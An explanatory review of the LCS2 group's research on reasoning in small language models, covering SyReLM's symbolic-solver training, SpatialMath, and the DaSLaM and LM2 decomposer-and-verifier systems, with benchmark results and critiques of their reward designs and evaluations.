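# Tanmoy Chakraborty's LCS2 research on reasoning in small and large language models

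## Why an IIT Delhi group studies reasoning in small language models

Tanmoy Chakraborty is a professor of electrical engineering and artificial intelligence at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi (IIT Delhi), where he leads the Laboratory for Computational Social Systems (LCS2). In 2022 LCS2 still listed its address as IIIT-Delhi, a different university in the same city. Chakraborty moved to IIT Delhi that September, according to the biography he gave IEEE, and LCS2 has since described itself as a multi-institute group led by him and Md. Shad Akhtar. The group builds language models and applies them mainly to mental health counselling and cyber-informatics, according to the Indian Statistical Institute's speaker note on him. Since 2023 it has also tested whether a small language model can solve multi-step reasoning problems when it has to do only part of the work itself.

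### Language models and how they learn

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). After "7 plus 4 makes", a decent model puts most of the probability on "11". It computes these probabilities from its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model's size usually means its number of parameters. "Small" here means roughly 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, a size that a university group can train further on its own hardware.

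*Frugal LMs Trained to Invoke Symbolic Solvers Achieve Parameter-Efficient Arithmetic Reasoning* (Dutta, Sing and colleagues, 2023), an LCS2 paper, includes a word problem in which Jerry has 7 action figures on a shelf, adds some, removes 10 and ends up with 8. The question is how many he added. A model could answer "11" immediately, or it could use a **chain of thought** and first write out the intermediate steps, 7 − 10 = −3 and then 8 − (−3) = 11. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next.

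**Fine-tuning** is further training of an existing model on examples of one kind of task. For word problems, a researcher collects thousands of questions like Jerry's with worked answers, and the training adjusts the model's parameters to make such answers more probable. Dutta and colleagues saw several drawbacks in adjusting all the parameters. The model loses some of its general language ability and becomes biased towards the few problems it was just trained on. Most practitioners lack the necessary computing power, and every new task produces another full-sized model to store and run.

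A **LoRA adapter** (low-rank adaptation) avoids most of this. The original parameters stay fixed, and training changes only a small set of added weights. Suppose one layer has a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights, about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 8 consists of two thin grids, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. Their product has the same shape as the original grid, and the model adds the two together. The thin grids hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as the original grid.

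Unlike fine-tuning, which needs a worked answer to copy, **PPO** (proximal policy optimization) needs only a score. In this reinforcement-learning method, the model writes an answer to Jerry's problem, a reward function scores it (1 for "11", say, and 0 for anything else), and the update makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Dutta and colleagues used a form of PPO that compares the model in training with a frozen reference copy. For each token, it multiplies the ratio of the two models' probabilities by the "advantage", an estimate of how much better the result was than expected. It then subtracts a penalty that grows as the two sets of probabilities diverge. Without the penalty, a model can start producing odd text that happens to score well.

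### The benchmarks

LCS2's reasoning experiments draw on seven sets of questions.

| Benchmark | What a typical question asks | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | A one- or two-step sum in a short story, often with a number that plays no part: 12 people are on a bus that can hold 36, and 4 more get on. How many are on it now? | A number |
| MultiArith | A primary-school story that takes more than one operation, such as adding up two purchases and sharing them out equally | A number |
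| GSM8K | A longer school problem of about two to eight steps, such as a week's pay at two hourly rates after a deduction | A number |
| AQuA | An algebra problem of the kind found in graduate admission tests, such as when two trains at different speeds will meet | One of five options |
| MATH | A high-school competition problem in algebra, geometry, number theory and the like | An exact number or expression |
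| JEEBench | A physics, chemistry or mathematics problem from JEE Advanced, the entrance examination for the Indian Institutes of Technology | One option, several options or a number |
| MedQA | A patient's history, symptoms and test results from a medical licensing examination, followed by a question about the diagnosis or the next step | One of several options |

The usual score is accuracy, the percentage of final answers that are right. It gives full credit for a correct number even when the reasoning is faulty. The accuracy expected from guessing also varies by benchmark, and is about 20% on AQuA and close to zero on GSM8K. The questions themselves can also be inconsistent. In one SVAMP item that Dutta and colleagues reproduce, "you" have watched 21 films from a series of 17.

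The school and competition tests in this list are far too easy for the strongest models of late 2026. The LCS2 scores are interesting because they show what a model with a few billion parameters can do with help.

### The 50-billion-parameter threshold

In 2023 the common view was that small models could do very little chain-of-thought reasoning. Dutta and colleagues started from "multiple empirical findings" that it appeared only in models "beyond 50 billion parameters". Researchers called the ability emergent, meaning it seemed to appear only above a certain model size.

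Small models of the time did poorly on math word problems. In the group's own tests, GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, scored 9.45% on SVAMP and 0.61% on GSM8K, even with four worked examples in the prompt and a separate program to do the arithmetic. Vicuna, with 13 billion, scored 37.5% and 7.62%. Dutta and colleagues accepted that such models were weak at multi-step reasoning, but hypothesized that they could still translate a word problem into formal expressions for a symbolic solver, a program that evaluates such expressions exactly.

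The threshold might have reflected differences in training data rather than size. The large models of 2022 and 2023 differed from the small ones in both, so comparing them could not show which mattered. Later small models, trained on far more text, make a better test.

Srivastava, Cao and Wang (2025), in *ThinkSLM*, ran that test on a large scale. They evaluated 72 models from six families on 17 reasoning benchmarks and repeated every experiment three times. Some of the models were small from the start. Others were compressed versions of larger ones, produced by quantization (storing each parameter with fewer bits), by pruning (deleting parameters) or by distillation (training a small model to match a large one). For comparison they went up to 70 billion parameters. A selection of their results, in per cent except for the last column, which gives a score out of 100:

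| Model | GSM8K | GSM-Plus (altered GSM8K questions) | MR-Ben (finding errors in reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 84.74 | 68.33 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 83.45 | 67.10 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, pruned | 51.86 | 35.17 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 95.40 | 82.71 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 95.10 | 83.65 | 19.6 |

The threshold no longer holds for school arithmetic. A model half the size of GPT-J answers more than 80% of GSM8K questions correctly, slightly outperforming a Llama model with well over twice its parameters. Srivastava and colleagues attribute the strength of the Qwen2.5 family mainly to training, which used 18 trillion tokens of text, against 7 trillion for the previous generation, followed by fine-tuning and several stages of reinforcement learning. That explanation fits the results, and it means that a small model of this kind was not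 cheap to make. A university could hardly have produced one, though it can adapt one with a LoRA adapter.

Model size still matters a good deal when the questions change. On GSM-Plus, the two intact small models lose about 16 points and the two large ones lose 11 to 13, as one would expect if the small models relied more on familiar wording. The gap is wider in the last column, where the large models score about twice as high as the small ones. This matters for any plan to use a small model as a checker.

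Sorting lists of numbers exposes another difference, which GSM8K scores alone would not show. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, quantized to 4 bits, scores within half a point of the 70-billion-parameter Llama on GSM8K and needs about 11 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 269 for the Llama. On the sorting tasks, it averages 69.56%, while the Llama averages 97.33%.

The absolute figures warrant some caution. Srivastava and colleagues compared automatic scoring methods with human evaluation, then used GPT-4 to judge many of the answers, and found that it had marked some nonsense as correct.

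### Chakraborty's case for small models that cooperate

In a talk on 7 July 2026, summarised by IIIT Hyderabad (2026), Chakraborty argued that making models larger is neither sustainable nor sufficient for the next generation of AI. He proposed a future in which smaller models, each very good at particular tasks, work together on complex problems. He said that well-designed small models can often match or beat much larger systems, and that they are more efficient, easier to interpret and easier to deploy. He had made a similar case in Kolkata on 7 March 2025, at the Indian Statistical Institute's *MIU Annual Workshop on Machine Intelligence and Applications 2025* (2025). His abstract for that talk begins with the cost of large models, their energy use and people's limited access to them.

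The fullest written version of the argument is a position paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. In *Position*, Goel, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) base their argument about carbon emissions on scaling laws, formulas fitted to past training runs that predict a model's loss (its error in predicting text) from its size and its training data. Emissions from training rise in proportion to the number of parameters times the amount of data. Loss falls far more slowly, roughly as the number of parameters to the power −0.08. They calculate that a 10% gain in performance multiplies emissions by 1.1 to the power 12.5, or about 3.3. The paper mistakenly reports this as "329% more" emissions, when a factor of 3.29 is an increase of 229%. The corrected figure still supports their point about diminishing returns.

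Access matters to Goel, Sengupta and Chakraborty as much as carbon does. In their conference slides for *Enough of Scaling LLMs! Let's Focus on Downscaling*, they warn that continued scaling leaves smaller institutions behind. They work in a university laboratory, so the warning is partly about their own position, but it is still true.

The most concrete argument about interpretability is in the 2023 paper, where Dutta and colleagues wrote that building skills such as arithmetic or logic into one massive, opaque model makes its failures hard to diagnose. If the model instead writes a program for a symbolic solver, a person can read the program and find the faulty line. This benefit comes from dividing the work, so a large model could have it too.

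It is less clear how the small models should cooperate. The position paper proposes pruning a large model into several small ones, training each on its own domain and combining them in an ensemble. Goel and colleagues derive a condition under which such an ensemble reaches a lower loss than the original model with the same amount of computation. For the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3, they conclude that eight pruned versions of about 1 billion parameters each would be enough.

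Goel and colleagues calculated this result but did not build the ensemble. They took several of the constants, under what they call "loose assumptions", from a study mainly of convolutional networks, an older design used chiefly for images. Lower loss also does not guarantee better reasoning. Their method starts with pruning, which did serious damage in the ThinkSLM evaluation. The pruned 8-billion-parameter Llama lost more than 30 points on GSM8K, and Srivastava and colleagues saw pruned models give answers unrelated to the question. Goel and colleagues hope that further training on each domain will repair the damage.

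They also acknowledge that small models may be less precise than large ones in "multifaceted reasoning" and may do worse on tasks that call for expertise in several fields. They cite earlier pruning work showing that factual recall starts to suffer badly once more than 30% of a model's weights are removed, while models can still learn from examples in the prompt after losing 60 to 70%. Ensembles also take longer to respond.

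The Kolkata abstract describes a different kind of cooperation, the one LCS2 has tried on reasoning problems, in which the models have different jobs. A decomposer breaks the problem into subquestions, and another model answers them. Chakraborty said this arrangement allows smaller models "to excel in complex reasoning tasks". The group has tested this idea in several forms, using a symbolic solver to do the calculation, separate models to break down and check a problem, or a larger model to supply the training.

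A fair test has to compare each system with the same small model on its own, both before and after ordinary fine-tuning, since fine-tuning alone can raise scores a great deal. It also has to account for the help used to build the system. For example, Dutta and colleagues had the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT draft the programs their small models learned from, then discarded the faulty ones by hand. The finished system is small enough for a university to run, but building it this way required a model many times its size.

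## Translating word problems into programs that a symbolic solver runs

To solve Jerry's action-figures problem, a model has to work out how the quantities in the story relate and do the arithmetic. A model that writes a chain of thought does both in the same text, and a mistake in either makes the answer wrong. SyReLM, which Dutta and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2024, separates the two. A small language model translates the problem into a formal program, and a symbolic solver runs the program to get the answer.

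*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) had already divided the work this way with Codex, a large OpenAI model trained on code. The prompt contains a few worked examples whose solutions are Python programs. In one, a man has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each, so the program sets `tennis_balls` to 5 and `bought_balls` to `2 * 3`, then adds them. Codex writes a similar program for the new question, and a Python interpreter runs it. This method solved 72.0% of GSM8K questions, compared with 65.6% for chain-of-thought prompting. The gap was far wider when one number in each question was replaced with a random integer of up to seven digits, with PAL scoring 61.2% and chain of thought 23.1%. When Codex had to work out the program's result itself, without the interpreter, it scored only 23.2% on the original questions.

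PAL involves no training, so it needs a model that already writes good programs. GPT-J and Vicuna often wrote bad ones, and SyReLM trains them to write better ones.

### From a story to a program

Vicuna can write Python, and it is instructed to write a function that states how many variables the problem needs, assigns each a value with a comment on its meaning, and explains the calculation in further comments. The comments keep some of the readability of a chain of thought.

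For the smaller GPT-J, Dutta and colleagues invented a simpler language. A `find` line takes a quantity from the question, an arithmetic line combines quantities, and a `return` line gives the answer. The training examples use nine operations, though addition, subtraction, multiplication and division account for about 98% of the uses. Jerry starts with 7 figures, adds some, removes 10 and ends up with 8:

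| Pseudocode | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `var1 = find(figures on shelf)` | 7 | The number at the start |
| `var2 = find(figures added)` | ? | The unknown |
| `var3 = find(figures removed)` | 10 | The number taken away |
| `var4 = subtract(var1, var3)` | 7 − 10 = −3 | What the shelf would hold if Jerry had added nothing |
| `var5 = find(figures now)` | 8 | The number at the end |
| `var6 = subtract(var5, var4)` | 8 − (−3) = 11 | The number he must have added |
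| `return(var6)` | 11 | The answer |

GPT-J stops after each arithmetic line, and a small parser calculates the result and adds it to the text as a comment before the model continues. In a problem about figures on a shelf, for example, 7 + x − 10 = 8, so x = 8 − (−3). The intermediate value of −3 is algebraically correct, even though a shelf can't hold a negative number of figures. The parser guarantees that 7 − 10 comes out as −3, but GPT-J still has to choose which two numbers to subtract and in which order.

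### Training the translator

The training problems come from three existing collections: ASDiv, MAWPS and an English translation of the Chinese set Math23K. InstructGPT drafted programs for 12,876 of them. Discarding the faulty ones left 7,920 pseudocode examples and 6,665 Python ones, so even the large model's drafts failed 38% of the time in pseudocode and 48% in Python. Some odd questions remained, including one that seems to say that 40 people using a short rope were twice as many as 80 using a long one.

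Training has two stages, and both change only a LoRA adapter. The first is ordinary fine-tuning on these reference programs, which teaches the model to imitate them but ignores whether the model's own programs work. The symbolic solver is not differentiable, so the error in the final answer cannot be backpropagated through it. Dutta and colleagues therefore use PPO for the second stage, which runs for 20,000 steps. All of the training fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU.

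The score is the sum of four rewards. In the formulas below, small letters refer to the model's program and capitals to the reference program:

- R1 is 1 if the program compiles and 0 if it does not.
- R2 = 1 − |v − V| / V, where v and V are the numbers of variables.
- R3 adds 1 for each arithmetic operator that matches the reference, and subtracts 1 for each missing operator and 0.5 for each unnecessary one.
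- R4 = 1 − |y − Y| / Y, where y and Y are the final answers.

Dutta and colleagues wanted the model to learn something even from wrong programs. If only correct answers earned a reward, a weak model would rarely get any feedback. But partial credit can point the wrong way. Here are the scores for three programs for Jerry's problem, with the one above as the reference:

| Program | Answer | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | Total |
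|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 − 10 = −3, then 8 − (−3) | 11 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 − 7 = 3, then 8 − 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.45 | 4.45 |
| 8 + 10 = 18, then 18 − 7 | 11 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

The last program is correct and arguably more natural than the reference, but it receives a much lower reward than the wrong program above it because it uses an addition where the reference has a second subtraction. R3, which rewards resemblance to the reference, also grows with the number of operators, while R4, which rewards correctness, never exceeds 1, so R3 can outweigh R4 on longer problems.

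### What the training achieved

Accuracy in per cent, from Dutta and colleagues:

| System | SVAMP | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 4-shot prompting | 9.45 | 2 | 0.61 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning alone | 31.6 | 42.16 | 2.2 |
| GPT-J, SyReLM | 40.1 | 53.16 | 3.5 |
| GPT-J, PAL | 22.33 | 6.79 | 8.25 |
| Toolformer (based on GPT-J) | 29.4 | – | – |
| Vicuna, 4-shot prompting | 37.5 | 29 | 7.62 |
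| Vicuna, fine-tuning alone | 42.5 | 48.3 | 29.8 |
| Vicuna, SyReLM | 56.65 | 59 | 35.2 |
| Vicuna, PAL | 53.7 | 49.4 | 27.5 |
| GPT-3.5, standard 8-shot prompting | 64.8 | 34.0 | 15.1 |

The models in the 4-shot rows already had a symbolic solver to run their programs, so the rise on SVAMP from 9.45% to 40.1% for GPT-J, and from 37.5% to 56.65% for Vicuna, comes from better translation. Subtracting one row from the next shows how much each stage of training contributed, in percentage points:

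| Model and benchmark | Gain from fine-tuning | Further gain from PPO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, SVAMP | 22.15 | 8.5 |
| GPT-J, MultiArith | 40.16 | 11.0 |
| GPT-J, GSM8K | 1.59 | 1.3 |
| Vicuna, SVAMP | 5.0 | 14.15 |
| Vicuna, MultiArith | 19.3 | 10.7 |
| Vicuna, GSM8K | 22.18 | 5.4 |

Fine-tuning on the filtered InstructGPT programs produced most of the improvement in five of the six cases. PPO helped in all six, and on SVAMP it improved Vicuna nearly three times as much as fine-tuning had.

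Dutta and colleagues argue that the gain from PPO mostly increases with the difficulty of the dataset, which they rank from MultiArith to SVAMP to GSM8K, and that the rewards therefore help the model generalise to harder tasks. The evidence is mixed. Vicuna gains more on SVAMP than on MultiArith, but both Vicuna and GPT-J gain least on GSM8K. GPT-J's gains do rise in that order as a proportion of its earlier score, though the largest is from 2.2% to 3.5%. The ranking is also doubtful. They say they based it on the untrained models' performance, yet both models score higher on SVAMP than on MultiArith with 4-shot prompting.

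The ablation, which removed one reward at a time, shows that PPO can also hurt performance. Without R4, the reward for the answer, Vicuna scores 31.08% on SVAMP, 11 points below the version trained without PPO. Without R2 or R3, it scores about 26% on GSM8K, again worse than fine-tuning alone. GPT-J's results are less consistent. For example, removing R1 raises its MultiArith score from 53.16% to 57.66%. This could be noise, since Dutta and colleagues give no error bars, or GPT-J may have had little left to learn about writing valid pseudocode.

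PAL is a stronger baseline than 4-shot prompting, though neither trains the model. With PAL, Vicuna reaches 53.7% on SVAMP, only 3 points behind SyReLM. SyReLM's lead is larger on MultiArith (about 10 points) and GSM8K (about 8 points).

With GPT-J on GSM8K, PAL scores 8.25%, compared with 3.5% for Dutta and colleagues' method. They attribute this to their pseudocode, which needs more statements than Python and is poorly suited to percentages and interest. They also write that GPT-J cannot generate Python, which is hard to reconcile with PAL's score, since PAL relies on Python. Their output limit may also have lowered the score, because they capped GPT-J at 120 tokens, compared with 512 for Vicuna. The short program for the Jerry problem already takes roughly 100 tokens, so some GSM8K programs may not have fit.

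The choice of training data probably inflated the scores on the other two benchmarks. MultiArith is part of MAWPS, and SVAMP's creators built it by varying problems from ASDiv. Dutta and colleagues do not report removing any overlap. GPT-J improved from 2% to 53% on MultiArith but barely improved on GSM8K, as one would expect if it had learned to translate familiar kinds of problem.

*Toolformer* (2023) describes another way to give GPT-J a calculator. The model learns from general web text with tool calls inserted, and it calls the calculator on 97.9% of the mathematical test questions. It scores 29.4% on SVAMP, but only 6.3% with the calls disabled. SyReLM's 40.1% is clearly better, but GPT-J had reached 31.6% after fine-tuning alone. That fine-tuning used thousands of word problems with worked programs, which Toolformer did not have, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether a symbolic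 solver beats a calculator.

Dutta and colleagues also say Vicuna with SyReLM is comparable to GPT-3.5 on SVAMP and GSM8K. Those GPT-3.5 scores come from standard prompting, where the examples show only questions and final answers. This can greatly understate a model's ability. Codex scored 19.7% on GSM8K with such a prompt and 65.6% when Gao and colleagues prompted it to write a chain of thought.

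### Exact answers to misread problems

Before training, 9% of Vicuna's programs had invalid Python syntax. Dutta and colleagues report that the figure is zero with SyReLM. Vicuna still gets 43% of SVAMP problems wrong, so if that count is right, almost all of its errors are in valid Python programs.

They checked a random sample of 100 wrong answers and describe three types of error, without saying how common each is. In their example of "wrong code syntax", a program about books and films, Vicuna writes the numbers in a comment, which Python ignores, and then subtracts variables it never defined. This seems to contradict the figure of zero, unless the count leaves out programs that Python can parse but that fail when run.

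The second type is an irrelevant answer. Vicuna is asked how many people are on a bus after 4 join the 12 already there. It writes a function that returns a message that the bus is overcrowded if the total exceeds the limit of 36. Since 16 is below 36, the function returns nothing.

In the third type of error, the reasoning itself is wrong. In one problem, Debby drank 109 bottles of water a day for 74 days, and the question is how many she bought. Vicuna multiplies the two numbers and gets the right answer, 8,066, but then subtracts 109 × 74 from it and returns 0.

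GPT-J makes similar mistakes. In one problem, a painter has 12 rooms to paint at 3 hours each and has finished 4 of them. GPT-J doesn't subtract the 4 finished rooms, so it answers 36 hours instead of 24. On GSM8K, about 17% of its programs have invalid syntax (15% according to the appendix) and 3.5% of its answers are right, so in roughly four cases out of five it writes valid pseudocode for the wrong calculation.

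The symbolic solver calculates 109 × 74 correctly both times, but it cannot detect a misread problem because it receives only the program. Vicuna's error rate on SVAMP generally rises with the number of lines a solution needs. This would happen even if every line were equally hard, because errors compound. If each line had a 95% chance of being right, a four-line program would be right 81% of the time and an eight-line program 66%.

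### SpatialMath: the same difficulty with diagrams

LCS2 applied the idea of a separate translation step to geometry in *SpatialMath* (Bajpai, Bhandari and colleagues, Findings of EACL 2026), a project with Akshay Nambi of Microsoft Research. One model describes the diagram in words, and another writes out the steps and the answer. Bajpai, Bhandari and colleagues call the reasoning symbolic, but no outside program does the calculation, so SpatialMath lacks SyReLM's guarantee of correct arithmetic.

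GPT-4o wrote the descriptions and worked solutions for training, and Bajpai and colleagues kept only the 1,690 solutions whose final answer was correct. The test set has 500 items, 100 in each of five formats. In the "text-dominant" format the question spells out most of what the diagram shows, while in the "vision-only" format everything is in the image. They built the system on two models, Phi-4 and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, the second of which is well above 13 billion parameters. Accuracy in per cent:

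| Training | LLaVA-NeXT-34B, all formats | Phi-4, all formats | Phi-4, text-dominant | Phi-4, vision-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 | 28.2 | 34.0 | 20.0 |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 18.0 | 33.4 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| One model trained on descriptions and steps | 19.2 | 24.6 | 35.0 | 19.0 |
| SpatialMath, two models | 23.0 | 43.6 | 53.0 | 31.0 |

Dividing the work clearly helps Phi-4 overall. It beats ordinary fine-tuning by 15 points when the text already contains most of the information, but has no advantage when the model has to get everything from the image. Giving the descriptions to an untrained Phi-4 raises its score only from 28.2% to 30.4%. Most of the remaining gain comes from training the second model to reason.

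Smaller models have more trouble writing the descriptions. LLaVA-OV-7B, with 7 billion parameters, scores 30.6% on its own and 35.6% with descriptions from the 34-billion-parameter model. When Bajpai and colleagues trained it for both roles, so that it worked from its own descriptions, its score fell to 22.6%.

In one of their examples, a bad description leads the model to a wrong answer. In a triangle ABC with AB = AC, a line AD runs parallel to BC, and "angle 1" measures 70°. Angle 1 lies between CA and AD, so the angles at C and B are both 70° and angle BAC is 40°. The description wrongly places angle 1 between AB and AC. The model answered 40° without the description and 70° with it.

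When LLaVA-NeXT-34B received descriptions but no training in reasoning, the descriptions corrected 61 of its 500 answers and made 54 correct ones wrong. Bajpai and colleagues then trained another model to reject harmful descriptions. It accepted only 49, which corrected 8 answers and made 4 wrong. The ratio of corrections to new errors improved, but the overall gain fell from 1.4 points to 0.8.

### Where small models fail now

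GPT-J and Vicuna are old models, and newer small ones are much better at school arithmetic. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, tested translation and calculation separately on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In one task the model wrote an expression for a word problem, and in another it evaluated a given expression. Without a chain of thought, the models did better on GSM8K at writing expressions than at evaluating them. GSM8K problems take several steps of calculation. On SVAMP, where the calculation takes one step, the small models were often better at evaluating expressions.

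These results strengthen the case for a symbolic solver on longer problems. A chain of thought raised accuracy on the calculation task by 59 points on average, but by only 7 points when the models had to write an expression with letters in place of numbers. On that task, it raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy from 45.7% to 56.7%. Fitting a whole problem into one general expression is probably harder than writing a program line by line, as SyReLM does, so SyReLM's translations may be more accurate, but a model can still make many mistakes before the solver runs.

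In one test on logic puzzles, the difficulty lay in the translation. Ramírez and Alvarez (2026), in *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models*, ran compressed models of about 4 billion parameters on a laptop. Each of the 120 puzzles describes three, five or seven objects and asks for their order. The model translates each clue into a constraint, such as "A comes before B" or "C is in position 2", and a symbolic solver tries every possible order. Given correct translations, the solver solved all 120 puzzles.

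Qwen3-4B scored 27.5% using its own translations, lower than the 31.7% it scored by answering directly. The drop was larger for Gemma-3n-E4B, from 35.0% to 10.8%. Yet 93% of Gemma's translations ran without trouble, so valid code was a poor sign of a correct translation, as it was with Vicuna.

Ramírez and Alvarez then added a program that compares each constraint with the sentence it came from and corrects common mistakes, such as two objects in the wrong order. Qwen's score rose to 93.3%. On the puzzles with seven objects, it scored 92.5%, compared with 2.5% when it answered directly. Gemma's score rose only to 37.5% because about half of the necessary constraints were still missing.

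The result for Qwen shows how much a symbolic solver can help once the translation is right. But the repair program made about three corrections per puzzle, so it did much of the translating. Its rules suit a tiny language of ordering constraints, and Ramírez and Alvarez had selected puzzles that this language could express. School word problems vary much more, so similar rules for them would be far harder to write.

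Newer reasoning models can fail in a different way, because they write a long chain of thought before the program. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) tests three such models on four sets of constraint problems. The models often started solving the problem when their only task was to translate it. Usually this just wasted effort, since the program then searched for the answer independently. Occasionally the program printed the answer from the chain of thought, along with any mistake in it. The models did more premature solving when writing Python than when writing in languages designed for stating constraints.

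## Separate models to break down, solve and check a problem

A symbolic solver prevents calculation errors, but in SyReLM one small model still has to understand the whole problem. LCS2 has also built two systems that split the work between separate models, as Chakraborty described in Kolkata. In DaSLaM, a decomposer writes subquestions and a solver model answers them. LM2 adds a verifier to check the answers.

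The decomposers and the verifier have 13 billion parameters each. The main solver is text-davinci-003, a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model that the papers call GPT-3.5. Most of the experiments therefore test whether a small model can guide a much larger one.

### How errors multiply

Errors compound over a chain of reasoning, as they do over the lines of a SyReLM program. If a model gets each of five steps right 90% of the time and nothing corrects its mistakes, it solves the whole problem 59% of the time. Improving accuracy on each step by just five percentage points, to 95%, raises that to 77%.

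Juneja, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *Small Language Models Fine-tuned to Coordinate Larger Language Models Improve Complex Reasoning*, make the same point with an equation that multiplies the probabilities of the steps. A model writing an ordinary chain of thought has to work out what to ask at each step and also answer it. DaSLaM, which they presented at EMNLP 2023, gives the first job to a separate model:

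1. The solver model answers the question with a chain of thought.
2. The decomposer, a LLaMA model with a LoRA adapter, receives the question and this first attempt, and writes a list of subquestions.
3. The solver model answers the subquestions in order. Each answer becomes part of the prompt for the next.
4. The solver model receives the original question again, below all the subquestions and answers, and gives its final answer.

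In its first attempt at one competition problem, the solver model, text-davinci-003, confused *a* with *a*². After the decomposer prompted it for the value of *a*, it reached the right answer. Because the two models exchange only text, the decomposer can work with a solver that is available only through a paid service.

### Training the decomposer

For the first stage of training, text-davinci-003 wrote subquestions for 7,000 problems from existing collections, and the decomposer learned to imitate them. The second stage uses PPO, as SyReLM does, but here the score depends on how the solver model responds to the subquestions. It is the sum of five rewards:

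| Reward | How it is calculated |
|---|---|
| Coverage | The number of different nouns and numbers in the subquestions, divided by the number in the original question |
| Relevance | For each subquestion, 1 if the answer gives the quantity asked for, plus a measure of how similar the question and answer are |
| Order of operations | The share of the reference solution's operations that the solver model performs in the same order |
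| Closeness to the reference | For each step, a positive score if the guided solution is more similar to the reference than the first attempt was, and a penalty if it is less similar |
| Correctness | 1 if the final answer is right |

The relevance reward can be high even when an answer is wrong. In an example from Juneja and colleagues, a good worker can paint a house alone in 12 hours, and the subquestion is how many good workers could paint it in 3 hours. The correct answer is 4. The solver model outputs 3 but receives a relevance reward of 1.70, because its answer gives a number of good workers in words similar to the subquestion's. A correct final answer to the whole problem adds only 1. The relevance reward also grows with the number of subquestions, which gives the decomposer an incentive to generate more than necessary.

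### Strong and weak solver models

Accuracy in per cent with text-davinci-003 as the solver model, where every row except AQuA is a category of the MATH benchmark:

| Questions | Chain of thought | GPT-3.5 prompted as decomposer | DaSLaM without the first attempt | DaSLaM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 41.6 | 45.4 | 53.2 | 54.5 |
| Number theory | 14.4 | 14.2 | 18.4 | 26.1 |
| Pre-algebra | 32.3 | 35.5 | 38.0 | 44.0 |
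| Algebra | 27.6 | 32.1 | 31.6 | 33.4 |
| Intermediate algebra | 16.4 | 18.4 | 20.8 | 24.8 |
| Geometry | 14.2 | 22.0 | 19.0 | 21.4 |
| Calculus | 14.0 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 18.2 |
| Probability and combinatorics | 16.4 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 21.4 |

The trained 13-billion-parameter decomposer beats the prompted GPT-3.5 in every subject except geometry. It was trained on problems from MATH and AQuA, so the result is good evidence for training a specialist but doesn't show how well that specialist handles unfamiliar subjects.

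Showing the first attempt to the decomposer adds 7.7 points in number theory but only 1.3 points on AQuA, which is about three of the 254 test questions.

Good subquestions are of little use if the solver model cannot answer them. With LLaMA 13B as the solver, scores are much lower. Plain chain of thought scores between 2% and 5% on the MATH categories, and DaSLaM scores between 3.4% and 8.3%. Accuracy almost doubles in several categories, as Juneja and colleagues point out, but the model still gets more than 90% of the problems wrong. On AQuA, accuracy rises from 17.7% to 22.0%, while guessing would give about 20%. A LLaMA solver with 33 billion parameters does little better, with a best MATH score of 9.1%.

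Even text-davinci-003 could fail as the solver. In one published failure, a train would normally take 10 hours at 100 miles an hour, but slows to 75 miles an hour after a quarter of the distance, so the journey takes 2.5 + 10 = 12.5 hours. The solver found the 2.5 in its first attempt and the 10 while answering the second subquestion. While answering the third, it wrote that three quarters of the distance *d*, divided by 75, is *d*/300 instead of *d*/100. In its final answer, it got a total of one hour and repeated the sum over and over. The decomposer had written all its subquestions in advance, so it could not react to the mistake.

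### LM2: concepts, one subquestion at a time and a verifier

Juneja, Dutta and Chakraborty (EMNLP 2024) designed their second system, LM² (Language Model Multiplex), to react to such mistakes. It keeps text-davinci-003 as the solver and uses two separately trained copies of LLaMA-2 13B, one as the decomposer and one as the verifier.

The decomposer first lists the concepts the problem requires, such as the binomial coefficient formula. It then writes one subquestion, the solver model answers it, and the verifier classifies the answer. The next subquestion depends on the answers so far. At the end, the solver model receives the original question with the concepts, subquestions and answers.

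The verifier has nine labels, four for the kind of mistake, four for its position and one for no mistake. An answer can receive several labels at once. During training, each label gives the decomposer a reward or a penalty, and some labels cause LM2 to ask a new subquestion:

| Verifier's label | Reward | Ask again? |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual mistake | −0.15 | Yes |
| Calculation mistake | −0.05 | No |
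| Procedural mistake | −0.15 | Yes |
| Misunderstood question | −0.20 | Yes |
| Mistake in the first step | −0.20 | Yes |
| Mistake in the first half | −0.12 | No |
| Mistake in the second half | −0.08 | No |
| Mistake in the last step | −0.08 | No |
| No mistake | +1 | No |

A conceptual mistake in the first step, for example, carries a penalty of 0.35. A discount factor reduces the rewards and penalties for later subquestions, because an early mistake can make every later step wrong.

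Unlike DaSLaM's, these rewards give no credit for a correct final answer, so the decomposer could score well by asking easy subquestions that do not lead to the solution.

Calculation mistakes have the smallest penalty because an external tool could handle them, but LM2 does not have one. Unless the mistake is in the first step, the wrong number stays in the prompt. In the paper's example, the sides *a*, *b* and *c* of a triangle form an arithmetic sequence and add up to 60. The solver model calculates that *a* + *c* is 20 instead of 40, and the verifier catches the error, but the next answer still starts from 20.

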